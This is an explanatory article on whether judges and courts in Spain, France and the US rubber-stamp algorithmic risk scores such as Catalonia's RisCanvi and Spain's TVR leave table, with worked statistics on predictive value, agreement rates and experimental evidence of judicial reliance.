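# Rubber-stamping of algorithmic risk assessments by sentence adjustment judges

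## What do sentence adjustment judges decide, and how does a risk score reach them?

A sentence adjustment judge decides how a convicted person serves a sentence, including whether a prisoner may go home for a weekend, move to an open regime or leave early on parole. In several countries the judge's file contains a risk level, usually "low", "medium" or "high", which prison or probation staff obtained from a risk assessment tool, a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into an estimate of future offending or breach. The tool can be a simple table of points, like the one Spain's state-run prisons use for leave, or a statistical model, like the Dutch probation service's OxRec. The worry is that judges rubber-stamp the risk level, meaning that they adopt it, or a proposal based on it, without examining the case themselves.

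How far a judge can examine a risk level depends on how staff produce it and on what travels with it to the court.

### The judges and their decisions

France created the *juge de l'application des peines*, or sentence adjustment judge, in 1958. Until then, the prison administration had decided how to adjust sentences. *Le dernier juge* (Giraud, 2014), which draws on hearings closed to the public, describes the judge's powers as unusually broad. The judge can put a prisoner on semi-liberty (out by day, back in the evening), order an electronic tag or grant parole. The judge can also replace a short prison term with community service after the trial court's decision has become final, a power that Giraud finds only in France and Belgium. A 2009 law raised the limit on prison terms that could be adjusted from one year to two, and a 2019 reform lowered it again. Trial courts can order some adjustments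 themselves when they pass sentence, and the French Sénat, in an October 2025 report, describes this growing division of work as a source of disruption.

Spain's equivalent, the *juez de vigilancia penitenciaria*, dates from the General Prison Act, the *Ley Orgánica 1/1979, de 26 de septiembre, General Penitenciaria* (1979). The judge decides on parole and must authorise any leave of more than two days for a prisoner in the ordinary regime. The prison administration grants the open regime, which Spanish law calls third grade, and the judge rules if the prisoner or the prosecutor appeals. In Italy, a single supervisory magistrate grants leave, while a court of professional judges and outside experts decides on semi-liberty and parole. In England and Wales, Canada and many American states, parole boards decide on early release, and their members need not be judges.

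All of these decisions involve a forecast, which risk assessment tools can inform, but use of the tools varies widely. *Outils actuariels de prédiction du risque de récidive et intelligence artificielle* (Vanderstukken, Letto and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of actuarial tools, which base their estimates on statistics about past offenders, as limited and contested in France. French practitioners fear that such tools will reduce professional judgement to a technical routine, and that tools meant to aid decisions will come to dictate them. France therefore offers little evidence on how sentence adjustment judges treat scores, even though its sentence adjustment judge is perhaps the best known. The best evidence comes from Spain, and the most detailed account of how a tool works comes from Catalonia, which runs its own prisons.

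### From items to a risk level

Researchers at the University of Barcelona built the Catalan tool, RisCanvi, with the Catalan prison service, which has used it since 2009. A survey of technology in justice by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2025) lists it as still in use.

RisCanvi has a 10-item screening version, which rates risk as low or high, and a 43-item complete version, which adds a medium level. Staff use the complete version for people who score high on screening and, from the start, for people convicted of violent offences. Each version separately estimates the risk of five outcomes: violence against oneself, violence inside the prison, violent reoffending, reoffending of any kind, and breach of the sentence, such as not returning from leave.

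Underneath, the arithmetic is simple. Each item has a weight, the computer adds up the weights of the items that apply, and a cut-off point converts the sum into a level. In symbols, the score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it does not. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, works through a case on the screening scale for violence inside the prison:

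| Item | Weight | Prisoner A | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted (not awaiting trial) | −3 | Yes | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Conduct problems in prison | 3 | No | 0 |
| Problems with drugs or alcohol | 3 | No | 0 |
| Lack of money | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Score | | | 2 |

The cut-off for "high" is 5, so Prisoner A is rated low risk, but the rating does not show how close the score was to the cut-off. The score would have reached 5 if an interviewer had recorded a drug problem, or if the same person, with the same history and lack of money, had been awaiting trial.

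A drug problem can end, but the history of violence is a static factor, meaning the prisoner cannot change it or remove its three points.

In 2010, experts chose the weights for violent reoffending, self-harm and violence inside the prison, and according to Dribia Data Research these weights have not changed since. For general reoffending and breach, a later version uses logistic regression, a statistical procedure that picks the weights that best fit past cases. These weights date from 2017. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−S)) converts the weighted sum S into a number between 0 and 1, and cut-offs then turn that number into a risk level, as before.

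Setting the cut-off means choosing which mistakes to accept, and statistics cannot determine that choice. Martínez Garay (2016), in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia*, retells an invented example from the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman. A tool sorts 1,000 people, of whom 100 will be violent, into risk levels. If the authorities detain only those at the top level, they detain 60 people needlessly and miss 50 violent people, making 110 mistakes in total. If they use the same tool, with the same power to tell the two groups apart, but detain everyone from level 1 upwards, they miss only 7 violent people but detain 450 people needlessly.

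### The route to the judge

Psychologists, social workers and other professionals in Catalan prisons interview each prisoner every six months, or more often if the prison finds a reason, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. They judge which risk factors apply and enter their answers into the program, which returns a risk level. A colleague acting as validator then confirms or changes the level.

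The level then goes into the report that the prison's team writes for the decision-maker when a prisoner applies for the open regime or parole. In Catalonia, the algorithm supplies part of this report, according to Pascual's (2021) El País article *RisCanvi*. The treatment board, which proposes or refuses leave and changes of regime in a Spanish prison, works from the team's assessment. If the board favours a long leave, it sends its proposal to the judge for approval. If it refuses, the prisoner can complain to the judge. The prosecutor gives an opinion before the judge rules, and either side can then appeal a decision on leave to the provincial court, the *Audiencia Provincial*.

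The board reads the team's report, the prosecutor reads the board's proposal, and the appeal court reads all of it. The "high risk" rating in four documents may therefore come from a single set of answers that one interviewer entered months earlier. A judge who treats the documents as four separate opinions would then be counting the same evidence several times.

In some places, a judge can get a second opinion. The supervision courts in Madrid have their own forensic psychologists, who advise the judge on how dangerous a prisoner is (Gómez Hermoso, *I y II informe sobre la eficacia de la predicción de peligrosidad*). Their assessment is most useful when they form a view before looking at the risk level the prison assigned.

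### What a flag was worth in 2014

We can use an official Catalan study from 2014 to calculate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend when the judge receives a risk level of "high" or "moderate". The study is dated, because the people in it left prison in 2010 and the prison service has revised parts of the tool, but it shows how the numbers work and how easily people misread them.

The study covered 3,414 people, according to the official bulletin, Invesbreu's *La taxa de reincidència penitenciària 2014*, and followed them for three and a half years on average. For 648 of them the researchers could compare a RisCanvi level with what happened afterwards. The outcome was violent reoffending that led back to prison. Martínez Garay reprints the figures:

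| RisCanvi level | People | Reoffended violently | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 34 | 26.2% |
| Moderate | 171 | 20 | 11.7% |
| Low | 347 | 16 | 4.6% |
| All | 648 | 70 | 10.8% |

The official study counted both high and moderate risk scores as a prediction of violence, called a flag here. The three measures below describe different things.

- Sensitivity is the share of people who reoffended that had a flag: 54 of 70, or 77%.
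- Specificity is the share of people who did not reoffend that had no flag: 331 of 578, or 57%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of people with a flag who reoffended: 54 of 301, or 18%.

Among 1,000 prisoners like these, about 110 will reoffend violently. The tool flags 77% of those 110, or about 85 people, and 43% of the other 890, or about 383 people. About 82% of the 468 flags are therefore false alarms.

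So many flags are wrong mainly because violent reoffending is uncommon: 43% of a large group is far more people than 77% of a small one. With p for the share who reoffend, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

With 11% of prisoners reoffending, 18% of those flagged reoffend. If 30% of prisoners reoffended, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 43%. A judge who knows only the sensitivity and specificity therefore cannot tell how likely a flagged prisoner is to reoffend.

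The official study reported the 77% sensitivity as accuracy "in the prognosis" and never said that 18% of prisoners with a medium or high risk level had reoffended. Martínez Garay warned that lawyers in particular would take the 77% for the chance that a flagged prisoner reoffends. AlgorithmWatch and Pascual, writing in El País, both made this mistake, telling readers that 77 of every 100 prisoners with a medium or high level had reoffended. AlgorithmWatch also correctly gave 82% as the share of wrong predictions, but called it a "false-positive rate", which is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged and was 43%.

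RisCanvi still has some value. People with a flag reoffended about four times as often as people without one, and 95% of those at the low level did not return for a violent offence. Martínez Garay considers the tool broadly in line with others, citing an international review by Seena Fazel and colleagues in which the median predictive value was 41% for violence tools and 23% for tools on sexual offending. That judgment is a little generous, since three quarters of the results for violence tools were above 27%. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct warnings, because supervision or treatment prevented the offence or the police never solved it.

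Her main objection is to how the number is used. RisCanvi is moderately good at ranking prisoners by risk. If a prison has 20 places on a treatment programme and 40 candidates, ranking is what it needs, and a false alarm does little harm. Leave and parole have no quota, so the judge has to know whether this prisoner's risk is high or low in absolute terms. The tools are much worse at judging that, and results for the same level vary widely from one group of prisoners to another. Her objection seems right, especially for the moderate level. In the 2014 figures, prisoners rated moderate had a violent reoffending rate of 11.7%, barely above the average for everyone assessed.

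### What a judge would need to know

The label alone gives a judge no grounds for questioning it, because the judge must first know which outcome it refers to. A high level for violent reoffending in the years after release does not show whether a prisoner will return from weekend leave. RisCanvi has a scale for breach, but breaches are so rare that it predicts them poorly. Férez-Mangas and Andrés-Pueyo (2015) counted about 90,000 leaves a year, with breaches in roughly 0.2% of them. The screening scale identified 5% of the prisoners who breached. When Dribia Data Research tested a later version, the screening scale identified none of them. The complete scale identified 44%, but it also gave a high level to 24% of assessments with no breach in the following six months. At those rates, about 99 in 100 high levels for breach are false alarms, although many of the prisoners in that count never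 had leave and so had no chance to breach.

A judge who can see the answers behind the score, such as that "problems with drugs" added three points, can ask who recorded the problem, when, and whether a later clean test contradicts it. With the score and the cut-off, the judge can also tell whether the result was close. The auditors found that RisCanvi's screens did not clearly show staff why a prisoner had received a particular risk level, so staff could not easily have passed the reasons on. They recommended showing the main factors in each case, and noted that prisoners and judges might ask for them too.

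The judge also needs the reoffending rate at that level, stated as how many of 100 people with this result reoffended, over how long, and in which years. Such figures go out of date. For people released in 2015, counting both medium and high results as flags, Dribia Data Research put the complete scale's sensitivity for violent reoffending at 55% and its specificity at 69%, compared with 77% and 57% in the older study. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but a judge relying on the 2014 figure would have overestimated the share of future violent offenders the tool flags. Even a current rate describes a group, and statisticians disagree about how much uncertainty to add when a court applies it to one person.

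General documentation does little to explain a prisoner's score. The Catalan government has opened a public register of the algorithms it uses, which AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry* presents as a way for citizens to see how these systems work. But a register entry cannot show how one prisoner came to score 5 rather than 2. Documents can also be wrong about the system. When the auditors compared RisCanvi's technical papers with the running code, they found that the cut-off for breach on the screening scale was 3.20 in the papers and 0.97 in the code.

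## How can rubber-stamping be told apart from honest agreement?

Honest agreement differs from rubber-stamping because it involves independent review, in which the judge forms a view from the case itself, can see how the score was produced and could reach a different result. The decision alone does not show whether such a review took place, since a judge could write "Leave refused, high risk" after an hour with the file or after ten seconds.

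The easiest evidence to get is the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the judge's conclusion matches the tool's output, but on its own it proves very little about whether judges are rubber-stamping.

### What an agreement rate hides

Two hypothetical judges each decide 1,000 requests for leave with the help of a fairly good tool. Judge Vidal studies every file and agrees with the tool in 900 cases, because the file usually supports the tool's assessment. Judge Roca opens no files and follows the tool except in the 100 cases where the prosecutor disagrees with it. Both judges therefore have an agreement rate of 90%.

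Suppose a software fault corrupts 50 of the next 1,000 scores, and anyone who reads the file can see the error. For example, a score might count a drug problem when the file holds three years of clean tests. Vidal corrects 45 of the 50. Roca still departs from the score only when the prosecutor does, which happens in 5 of the 50 cases.

| | Agrees with sound scores (950) | Agrees with faulty scores (50) | Overall agreement |
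|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Vidal | 855 (90%) | 5 (10%) | 86% |
| Judge Roca | 855 (90%) | 45 (90%) | 90% |

The judges' overall rates differ by four points, which a slightly different mix of prisoners could also produce. Their rates on the faulty scores differ by 80 points, but a researcher can see that gap only by finding out which scores were faulty. The agreement figures for the Catalan and Dutch tools have the same limitation.

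A low agreement rate doesn't prove that a judge reviewed the cases either. Roca could bring the rate down to 70% without opening a file by refusing leave to everyone convicted of certain offences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Depending on how the screen presented the advice, participants followed it when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong in 62% to 67% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have got right by always following it.

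According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the common measure of reliance does not distinguish people who rely on the output from people whose own judgement happens to match it. Such matches are to be expected in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* that a judge can draw on the same recorded facts as the tool, such as age and criminal history, as well as on things the tool cannot register, such as remorse. They add that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, so a judge who overrides a score may still agree with the forecast.

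### Whose conclusion did the judge adopt?

Prison staff handle the score before the judge does, so the complaint that "the judge rubber-stamped the algorithm" can refer to quite different events.

- Staff adopt the score. The program returns "high", the validator leaves it there and the treatment board refuses leave, without anyone comparing the level with the prisoner. The failure lies in the prison, even if the judge later examines the case with care.
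- The judge adopts the staff's proposal. The judge signs what the board sent and would have signed it if the board had used no tool. This can happen in a court that has never seen a risk score.
- The judge adopts the score against the staff's proposal. The board favours leave despite a "high" level, and the judge refuses it because of the level. Here the tool has outweighed people who know the prisoner. If the judge did not look into why they disagreed with it, this is the plainest case of rubber-stamping an algorithm.

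Agreement rates don't distinguish rubber-stamping from honest agreement. If the board's proposals match the tool's score in 950 of 1,000 cases, a judge who signs every proposal without looking at the scores will still agree with the tool 95% of the time. Only the other 50 cases can show whether the judge follows the board's proposals or the tool, so a study of judges should report those cases separately.

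*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites earlier research in which court officers adjusted a tool's inputs until the output fitted their own view of the person. Staff who do this will agree with the tool almost perfectly, even though it has not changed their minds.

Esthappan's own study documents another pattern, in which judges cite the score to justify a decision they have already made. He interviewed 27 judges who decide on pretrial release in four large American criminal courts, and he observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Judges cited the score when it supported a politically awkward decision. When it did not, they habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and gave other grounds. One judge admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. This is not strictly rubber-stamping, because the judge did not take the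 decision from the score. But the record shows the same thing as it would for rubber-stamping, a decision that matches the score and cites it, so anyone counting agreements will count it as deference to the tool.

### The hotline that displayed wrong scores

The most telling test is to look at cases in which researchers know the score was wrong. The best example, which involves call workers rather than judges, is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs investigation.

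In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that searches public records and displays a score from 1 to 20. One of its two models predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. If that prediction reached 18, the screen showed a flag, and a worker who wanted to close the case without an investigation needed a supervisor's approval. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real abuse cases, but they could recalculate the scores afterwards and compare the ones workers saw up to December 2017 with the correct ones.

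The workers treated cases with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was right, which they would not have done if they had followed the tool blindly. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases with an understated score to investigation and around 30% of the others. They sent 66% of all flagged cases to investigation, but 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They sent cases that should have been flagged to investigation at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

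The investigators' findings from their visits supported the workers. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were understated and to 15% of the rest.

The workers did use the tool. After it was introduced, the share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all cases that they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they still read each case, which was enough to judge it even if they hadn't noticed anything wrong with the software.

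The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reworked the data with regression models in a fuller version, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They confirm that workers caught understated scores, but they are less certain that workers caught overstated ones. Only 41 calls in their sample were flagged by mistake. Workers seem to have investigated these more often than similar unflagged calls, and the investigations seem to have led to services less often. This hints at automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, but 41 calls are too few to establish it. Still, the less certain finding, on overstated scores, is the one that matters to a prisoner whose risk a tool has overstated, especially where staff need a superior's approval to depart from the tool's risk level.

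Fogliato and colleagues also found that the glitch depended partly on the features of the case, so the wrongly scored cases may have differed from the others in real risk. People who treat right and wrong scores differently are not following them blindly, but treating them alike doesn't prove blind following, because the cases may really have been alike.

The test is also harder to apply to judges. The hotline workers had the call itself and direct access to the records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. A sentence adjustment judge often has only the report of the team that filled in the tool. An interviewer's mistake can therefore appear in both the score and the report, and even a judge who reads every page will miss it. A fair test would use only errors that a judge could find from the file, such as points scored for a drug problem when the report records none.

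A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, examined how Maryland judges responded to mistaken recommendations, using miscalculated sentencing guidelines rather than risk scores. When the recommended sentence for a violent offence was too low by mistake, judges became more lenient, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high by mistake. An overall agreement rate could not have revealed this difference.

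### Decisions with and without the score

Such well-documented errors are rare, so researchers more often compare decisions made with and without a score. The simplest way is to compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced, as the hotline study did with its 58% and 71%. But other things may change in the same month, such as the law, the staff or the kinds of cases. The effect may also fade, which a study that ends early would miss. Esthappan cites an evaluation by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply as official support for the tool waned.

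An experiment avoids the first problem by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge sees the score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after arrest whether to demand cash bail. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not, according to the counts in a 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

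Most of the agreement, then, had nothing to do with seeing the score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to isolate the rest by dividing the change in decisions by the share of cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the tool. The judge would have disagreed in 30.1% of cases, and seeing the recommendation reduced that by 5.6 percentage points. By this rough calculation, the judge switched to agreeing with the tool in about one in five of those cases. An alternative is to record the judge's view before revealing the score and count only the cases where the two differ.

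*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of the same tool in Utah, covering 9,855 first arrests. The Utah judges decided from paper files, without hearings or lawyers. Judges who did not see the score demanded cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all their cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it. Including the few cases in which judges released someone against the recommendation, judges agreed with the tool in about 42% of cases without the score and 48% with it.

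Seeing the score raised agreement with the tool by about six points in both Dane County and Utah. The Dane County judge agreed with the tool far more often than the Utah judges did, which can look like greater deference, but the gap arose largely because the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions in Dane County and milder than the judges' decisions in Utah.

These trials may underestimate the score's effect, because a judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn its patterns and apply them in the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues must assume that earlier cases do not affect later ones in this way, and they analyse only first arrests to make this more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how differences in judges' responsiveness can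 distort the estimate.

Even a perfect estimate of a score's influence on judges would not measure the quality of their review. A judge who reads the file, considers the score and changes course has done what the tool's designers hoped for. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. To apply this standard, a researcher again has to know which scores were wrong.

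### What rulings and interviews add

Written reasons are the easiest evidence for outsiders to obtain, and they are most useful when the prisoner has contested something specific. If a prisoner submits clean drug tests and the ruling repeats "high risk" without mentioning them, the judge has either not read them or not answered them. A bare mention of the score is much weaker evidence. In most of the hearings that Esthappan observed, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions, regardless of what the judge went on to decide.

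Combined with an experiment, though, judges' stated reasons could reveal when they cite the score to justify a decision they would have made anyway. If judges refuse leave equally often with and without the score but cite it whenever they have it, the score is affecting the wording of their rulings but not the result.

Interviews can reveal habits that judges would not admit to in their rulings. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown described looking into why a high score was high and whether to agree with it, which is close to independent review. But Judge Brown also found scores most useful when there was no time to go through the file. Classifying Judge Brown as either a careful reader or a rubber-stamper would be wrong on some days, so a study of judges needs to record how much time they spent on each case.

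Surveys reach more judges but also depend on their candour. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues that Esthappan cites, 63% of American judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. At least 16% of the judges therefore regularly made the recommended decision without regularly agreeing with the score. Some of them may have had their own reasons for those decisions, but the survey figures cannot show how many.

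## Do Spanish courts follow the risk table for prison leave?

Spain offers the most direct evidence on whether courts follow a risk score when they decide how a prisoner serves a sentence, because many of its appeal rulings on prison leave quote one. Staff in the state-run prisons produce the score by filling in the *Tabla de Variables de Riesgo* (TVR), or table of risk variables. In most of the published 2024 rulings that mention the table, the provincial court relied on its result, usually to refuse leave. It is harder to tell whether the judges checked the basis for the result, and there is little evidence about the sentence adjustment judges who rule before an appeal.

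### Where the table came from

The bodies of the three girls murdered in Spain's Alcàsser crime were found in early 1993. One of the perpetrators had failed to return from prison leave the year before. According to *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases*, an investigation by the Spanish journalism foundation Civio, the case led the Ministry of Justice to ask the psychologist Miguel Clemente for a tool to make decisions on leave more scientific.

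Clemente's team and prison staff started from 18 variables the prison administration had suggested, and added sex, age and length of sentence. They studied nearly 1,500 prisoners, of whom a third had not been on leave, a third had gone and returned, and a third had absconded. Ten factors remained after the analysis. Only 62 of the prisoners were women, and Margarita Aguilera, a lawyer who works with women in prison, objects that women breach leave for different reasons from men. Only 83 were from outside the European Union and had no ties to Spain, yet the table rates this group worst.

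### How ten answers become a percentage

The administration first instructed prisons to use the table in 1995. For most of the time since then, outsiders knew the ten factors but not their weights. Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho (2024) published the whole formula in *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR* after finding it in an undated bound report held by a few libraries.

Staff place the prisoner on a level for each factor. Level 0 is the most favourable, and each step up adds the factor's weight.

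| Factor | Weight | Top level | Added at top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with few or no ties to Spain | 1.5435 | 3 | 4.63 |
| Earlier escapes | 1.1522 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Drug dependency | 0.3338 | 2 | 0.67 |
| No leave in the last two years | 0.3979 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Threats, fights or pressure in prison | 0.3656 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Family problems | 0.3523 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Leave more than 400 km from the prison | 0.3271 | 1 | 0.33 |
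| Closed regime or repeated grave misconduct | 0.3071 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Established criminal career | 0.2507 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Previous convictions | 0.2364 | 1 | 0.24 |

The first factor depends on ties as well as nationality. Level 0 covers Spaniards and foreigners who have been settled in Spain for five years with work and residence permits. Level 1 is for EU citizens with good ties or institutional support, and level 2 is for foreigners whom a reliable person or association will look after during the leave. Level 3 is for people with neither ties nor such support.

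With w for each weight and l for each level, the formula comes down to

x = 2.03 + w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + w₁₀l₁₀

score = 1000 × eˣ / (1 + eˣ).

The 2.03 is the value when every factor is at level 0. Cut-offs then convert the score into a percentage and a risk level. A score up to 887.5 counts as 5%, or "very low". The upper limits for the next levels are 920 for "low" (10–15%), 942.5 for "normal" (20–35%), 959 for "high" (40–55%), 977 for "fairly high" (60–75%) and 996.5 for "very high" (80–95%). A score above 996.5 counts as 100%, the maximum.

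The prisoners below are invented, but their results follow from the published weights. Every factor that the description leaves out is at level 0.

| Prisoner | x | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniard with every factor at level 0 | 2.03 | 883.8 | 5%, very low |
| Spaniard with a previous conviction and sporadic drug use | 2.60 | 930.8 | 25%, normal |
| The same Spaniard, with no leave in the last two years | 3.00 | 952.4 | 50%, high |
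| EU citizen with good ties | 3.57 | 972.7 | 75%, fairly high |
| Foreigner whom an association will look after | 5.12 | 994.0 | 95%, very high |
| Spaniard who escaped and offended while at large | 5.49 | 995.9 | 95%, very high |
| Foreigner with no ties | 6.66 | 998.7 | 100%, maximum |

The foreigner in the last row has one conviction, no drug problem, no escapes and a record of recent leaves, but still scores worse than the Spaniard who committed a crime while on the run. Finding an association to vouch for the prisoner only lowers the result to 95%. In the formula, a lack of ties multiplies the odds of failure by e^4.63, or about 100. This figure comes partly from the data on those 83 prisoners and partly from the formula's assumption that every step up a factor adds the same amount to the exponent. The increase from level 0 to level 3 is therefore three times the increase from a Spaniard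 to an EU citizen with good ties.

In the second and third rows, the same Spaniard goes from "normal" to "high" just by having had no recent leave, so a refusal today can help justify the next one.

Fanega and colleagues also ran all 6,144 possible sets of answers through the formula. Only nine gave a low or very low risk, and 99.4% gave a high risk or worse, which they take as a sign of bias against prisoners. This count overstates the problem, because 15 in 16 of those sets describe somebody who scores for being foreign or for an escape, whereas almost 1,200 of the original 1,500 prisoners were Spanish. Fanega and colleagues accept that some sets are much more common than others. Still, a Spaniard with a fairly ordinary prison record can be rated high risk.

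### What the percentage is worth

A result of 50% does not mean that the prisoner has an even chance of absconding, because the researchers chose their sample so that half of those who had been on leave had failed to return, and the table of cut-offs then relabelled the scores. About 0.41% of leaves from Spanish prisons end with the prisoner failing to return, according to Chaves Pedrón (2025), in *Valoración penitenciaria del riesgo en los permisos de salida*. That rate would probably rise if prisons gave leave to everyone, but it would need to increase more than a hundredfold to match the "high" label.

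The labels also reflect a policy choice. Clemente told Civio that the scale should be centred on 50, and that the administration set the limit at 35 to keep more prisoners inside, even if this harmed their rehabilitation. He says that when his team raised this, officials replied that it was not up to them.

García reports in *Las prisiones españolas usan un algoritmo sin actualizar desde 1993*, the Spanish version of Civio's investigation, that the table's formula was right between 53% and 70% of the time in the study used to develop it, depending on the risk level. The lower figure is barely better than a coin toss, and a formula usually does worse on people outside the study that produced it. Chaves Pedrón knows of no research that establishes how well the table predicts.

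### What the judge receives

Under the prison administration's rules, the table goes in the judge's file. Dirección General de Instituciones Penitenciarias' *Instrucción 22/1996, de 16 de diciembre* (1996) required the result to have a "direct and very important" influence on treatment boards, though it did not bind them mathematically. At that time, a board had to give special reasons only if it departed from the report of its technical team, the prison professionals who study each request.

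The Dirección General de Instituciones Penitenciarias' *Instrucción 3/2008, de 6 de marzo, sobre salidas de los internos* (2008) softened the wording to "direct influence" but added a duty to give special reasons when the team's final report contradicts the table. A newer instruction replaced it in 2012 and, according to Civio, kept this duty. The duty also applies to a team that advises against leave despite a low score, but low scores are hard to get, so the extra work probably falls mainly on staff who favour leave.

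The duty does not apply to judges, but they see the result because, under the 2008 rules, the prison attached the table to its proposal for a first leave and to the file when a prisoner complained about a refusal. For later requests, staff could reuse the last table unless something relevant had changed, so the judge might see an old score.

Prisoners see much less. Borja, a former inmate of Valdemoro prison near Madrid, told Civio that his leave refusals contained the letters TVR and a small number, with no explanation. His first complaint went to the sentence adjustment judge. The lawyer Daniel Amelang says prisoners have not seen the board's report at that stage. Lawyers get it when they appeal to the provincial court. Fanega and colleagues point to a 2021 Constitutional Court judgment, which held that a prison had violated a prisoner's right to effective judicial protection by withholding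 the team reports used to justify a refusal. Where the practice Amelang describes continues, the first judge has to decide without hearing about errors in the table from the prisoner, who is best placed to spot them.

### The 2024 appeal rulings

In January 2025, Civio searched the public database of Spain's Judicial Documentation Centre for "TVR" and for the table's full name. It found 274 provincial court rulings from 2024 and read them all. The court itself referred to the table in 250 of them. These came from 19 provincial courts, with 102 from Madrid.

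The courts based their decision on the table's result in 206 of the 250 rulings, or 82%. In 169 rulings they refused leave because the result was between "high" and "maximum". In 37 they relied on the table to go against the treatment board. Civio does not present these as separate groups, so some refusals may belong to both, even though the two figures add up to 206.

The refusals alone are weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because most of them also matched what the board had decided.

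The 37 rulings against the board are more revealing because the board's recommendation conflicted with the score in those cases. Some refused leave that the board had recommended. A board that recommends leave despite a bad score has to give special reasons, so the court should have had arguments to answer. Civio did not report in how many of these rulings the court addressed them.

Some courts refused leave against the board's advice even though the table showed only a "normal" risk, which they called unacceptable. These judges overrode the table's risk level because they found it too lenient, and set a lower threshold for acceptable risk. They may have thought hard about how much risk to accept, or they may have used the number to support a refusal they already preferred.

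None of these figures shows how often Spanish courts follow the table. Civio searched for the table by name, so it missed rulings that don't mention it, and judges who mention a score are probably more likely than others to rely on it. The rulings are also all appeals, so they exclude refusals that prisoners accepted and approvals that prosecutors didn't appeal. The 250 rulings are very few compared with the number of leaves, which an earlier count put at about 90,000 a year.

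The administration may hold the missing figures. Civio asked the Interior Ministry how boards had decided at each risk level in 2023 and 2024, and how often nationality was the only factor that scored points. The ministry said it could not extract statistics from the table. After Civio complained to Spain's Transparency Council, the ministry supplied the number of leaves granted to Spaniards and to foreigners, but did not separate foreigners with ties from those without. Fanega and colleagues also conclude that they cannot measure how far boards and judges take the table into account.

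### One fact, two reasons

A ruling can count the same reason for refusing leave twice. Amelang describes courts that note that the prisoner is a foreigner and then add that the table shows a high risk of misuse. For the foreigner with no ties in the example above, the second reason is just the first expressed as a number. If staff moved that one factor to level 0, the result would fall from 100% to 5%. In another of Amelang's examples, a court lists a breach of the last leave, drug use and a high score, although the breach was the drug use.

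Staff also complete a checklist of "peculiar circumstances", which makes the repetition worse. Its items include whether the table's result is 65% or more and whether the prisoner faces deportation. A foreigner without ties always meets the first condition and may well meet the second. The file can then contain the missing ties, the 100% result, the tick for 65% or more and the tick for deportation, which a judge who reads quickly will see as four separate warnings.

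A judge could check whether the score adds anything by asking the prison to recalculate it without the fact that the ruling already mentions. If a foreigner without ties had also escaped and committed a new offence while at large, the score would still be 95% with the foreignness factor at level 0. The court would then have a separate ground for concern, but it should name the escape instead of the percentage.

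At least one court has refused to accept being foreign as a sufficient reason to deny leave. In a 2007 ruling that Chaves Pedrón quotes, the provincial court of Álava considered a foreign prisoner who was serving three years and had completed almost three-quarters of the sentence. The arguments against leave were the lack of social roots that goes with being foreign and the profit motive behind the crime, which the sentence had already punished. The court decided that the prisoner deserved some trust.

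### Does the table decide anything inside the prison?

The prison administration told Civio that the table is "just another tool" and that decisions really depend on the technical team's overall study. Some staff agree. María Yela, a prison psychologist since 1982, says boards turn down prisoners with good scores whom they consider unprepared, and support others with bad scores who need to get out.

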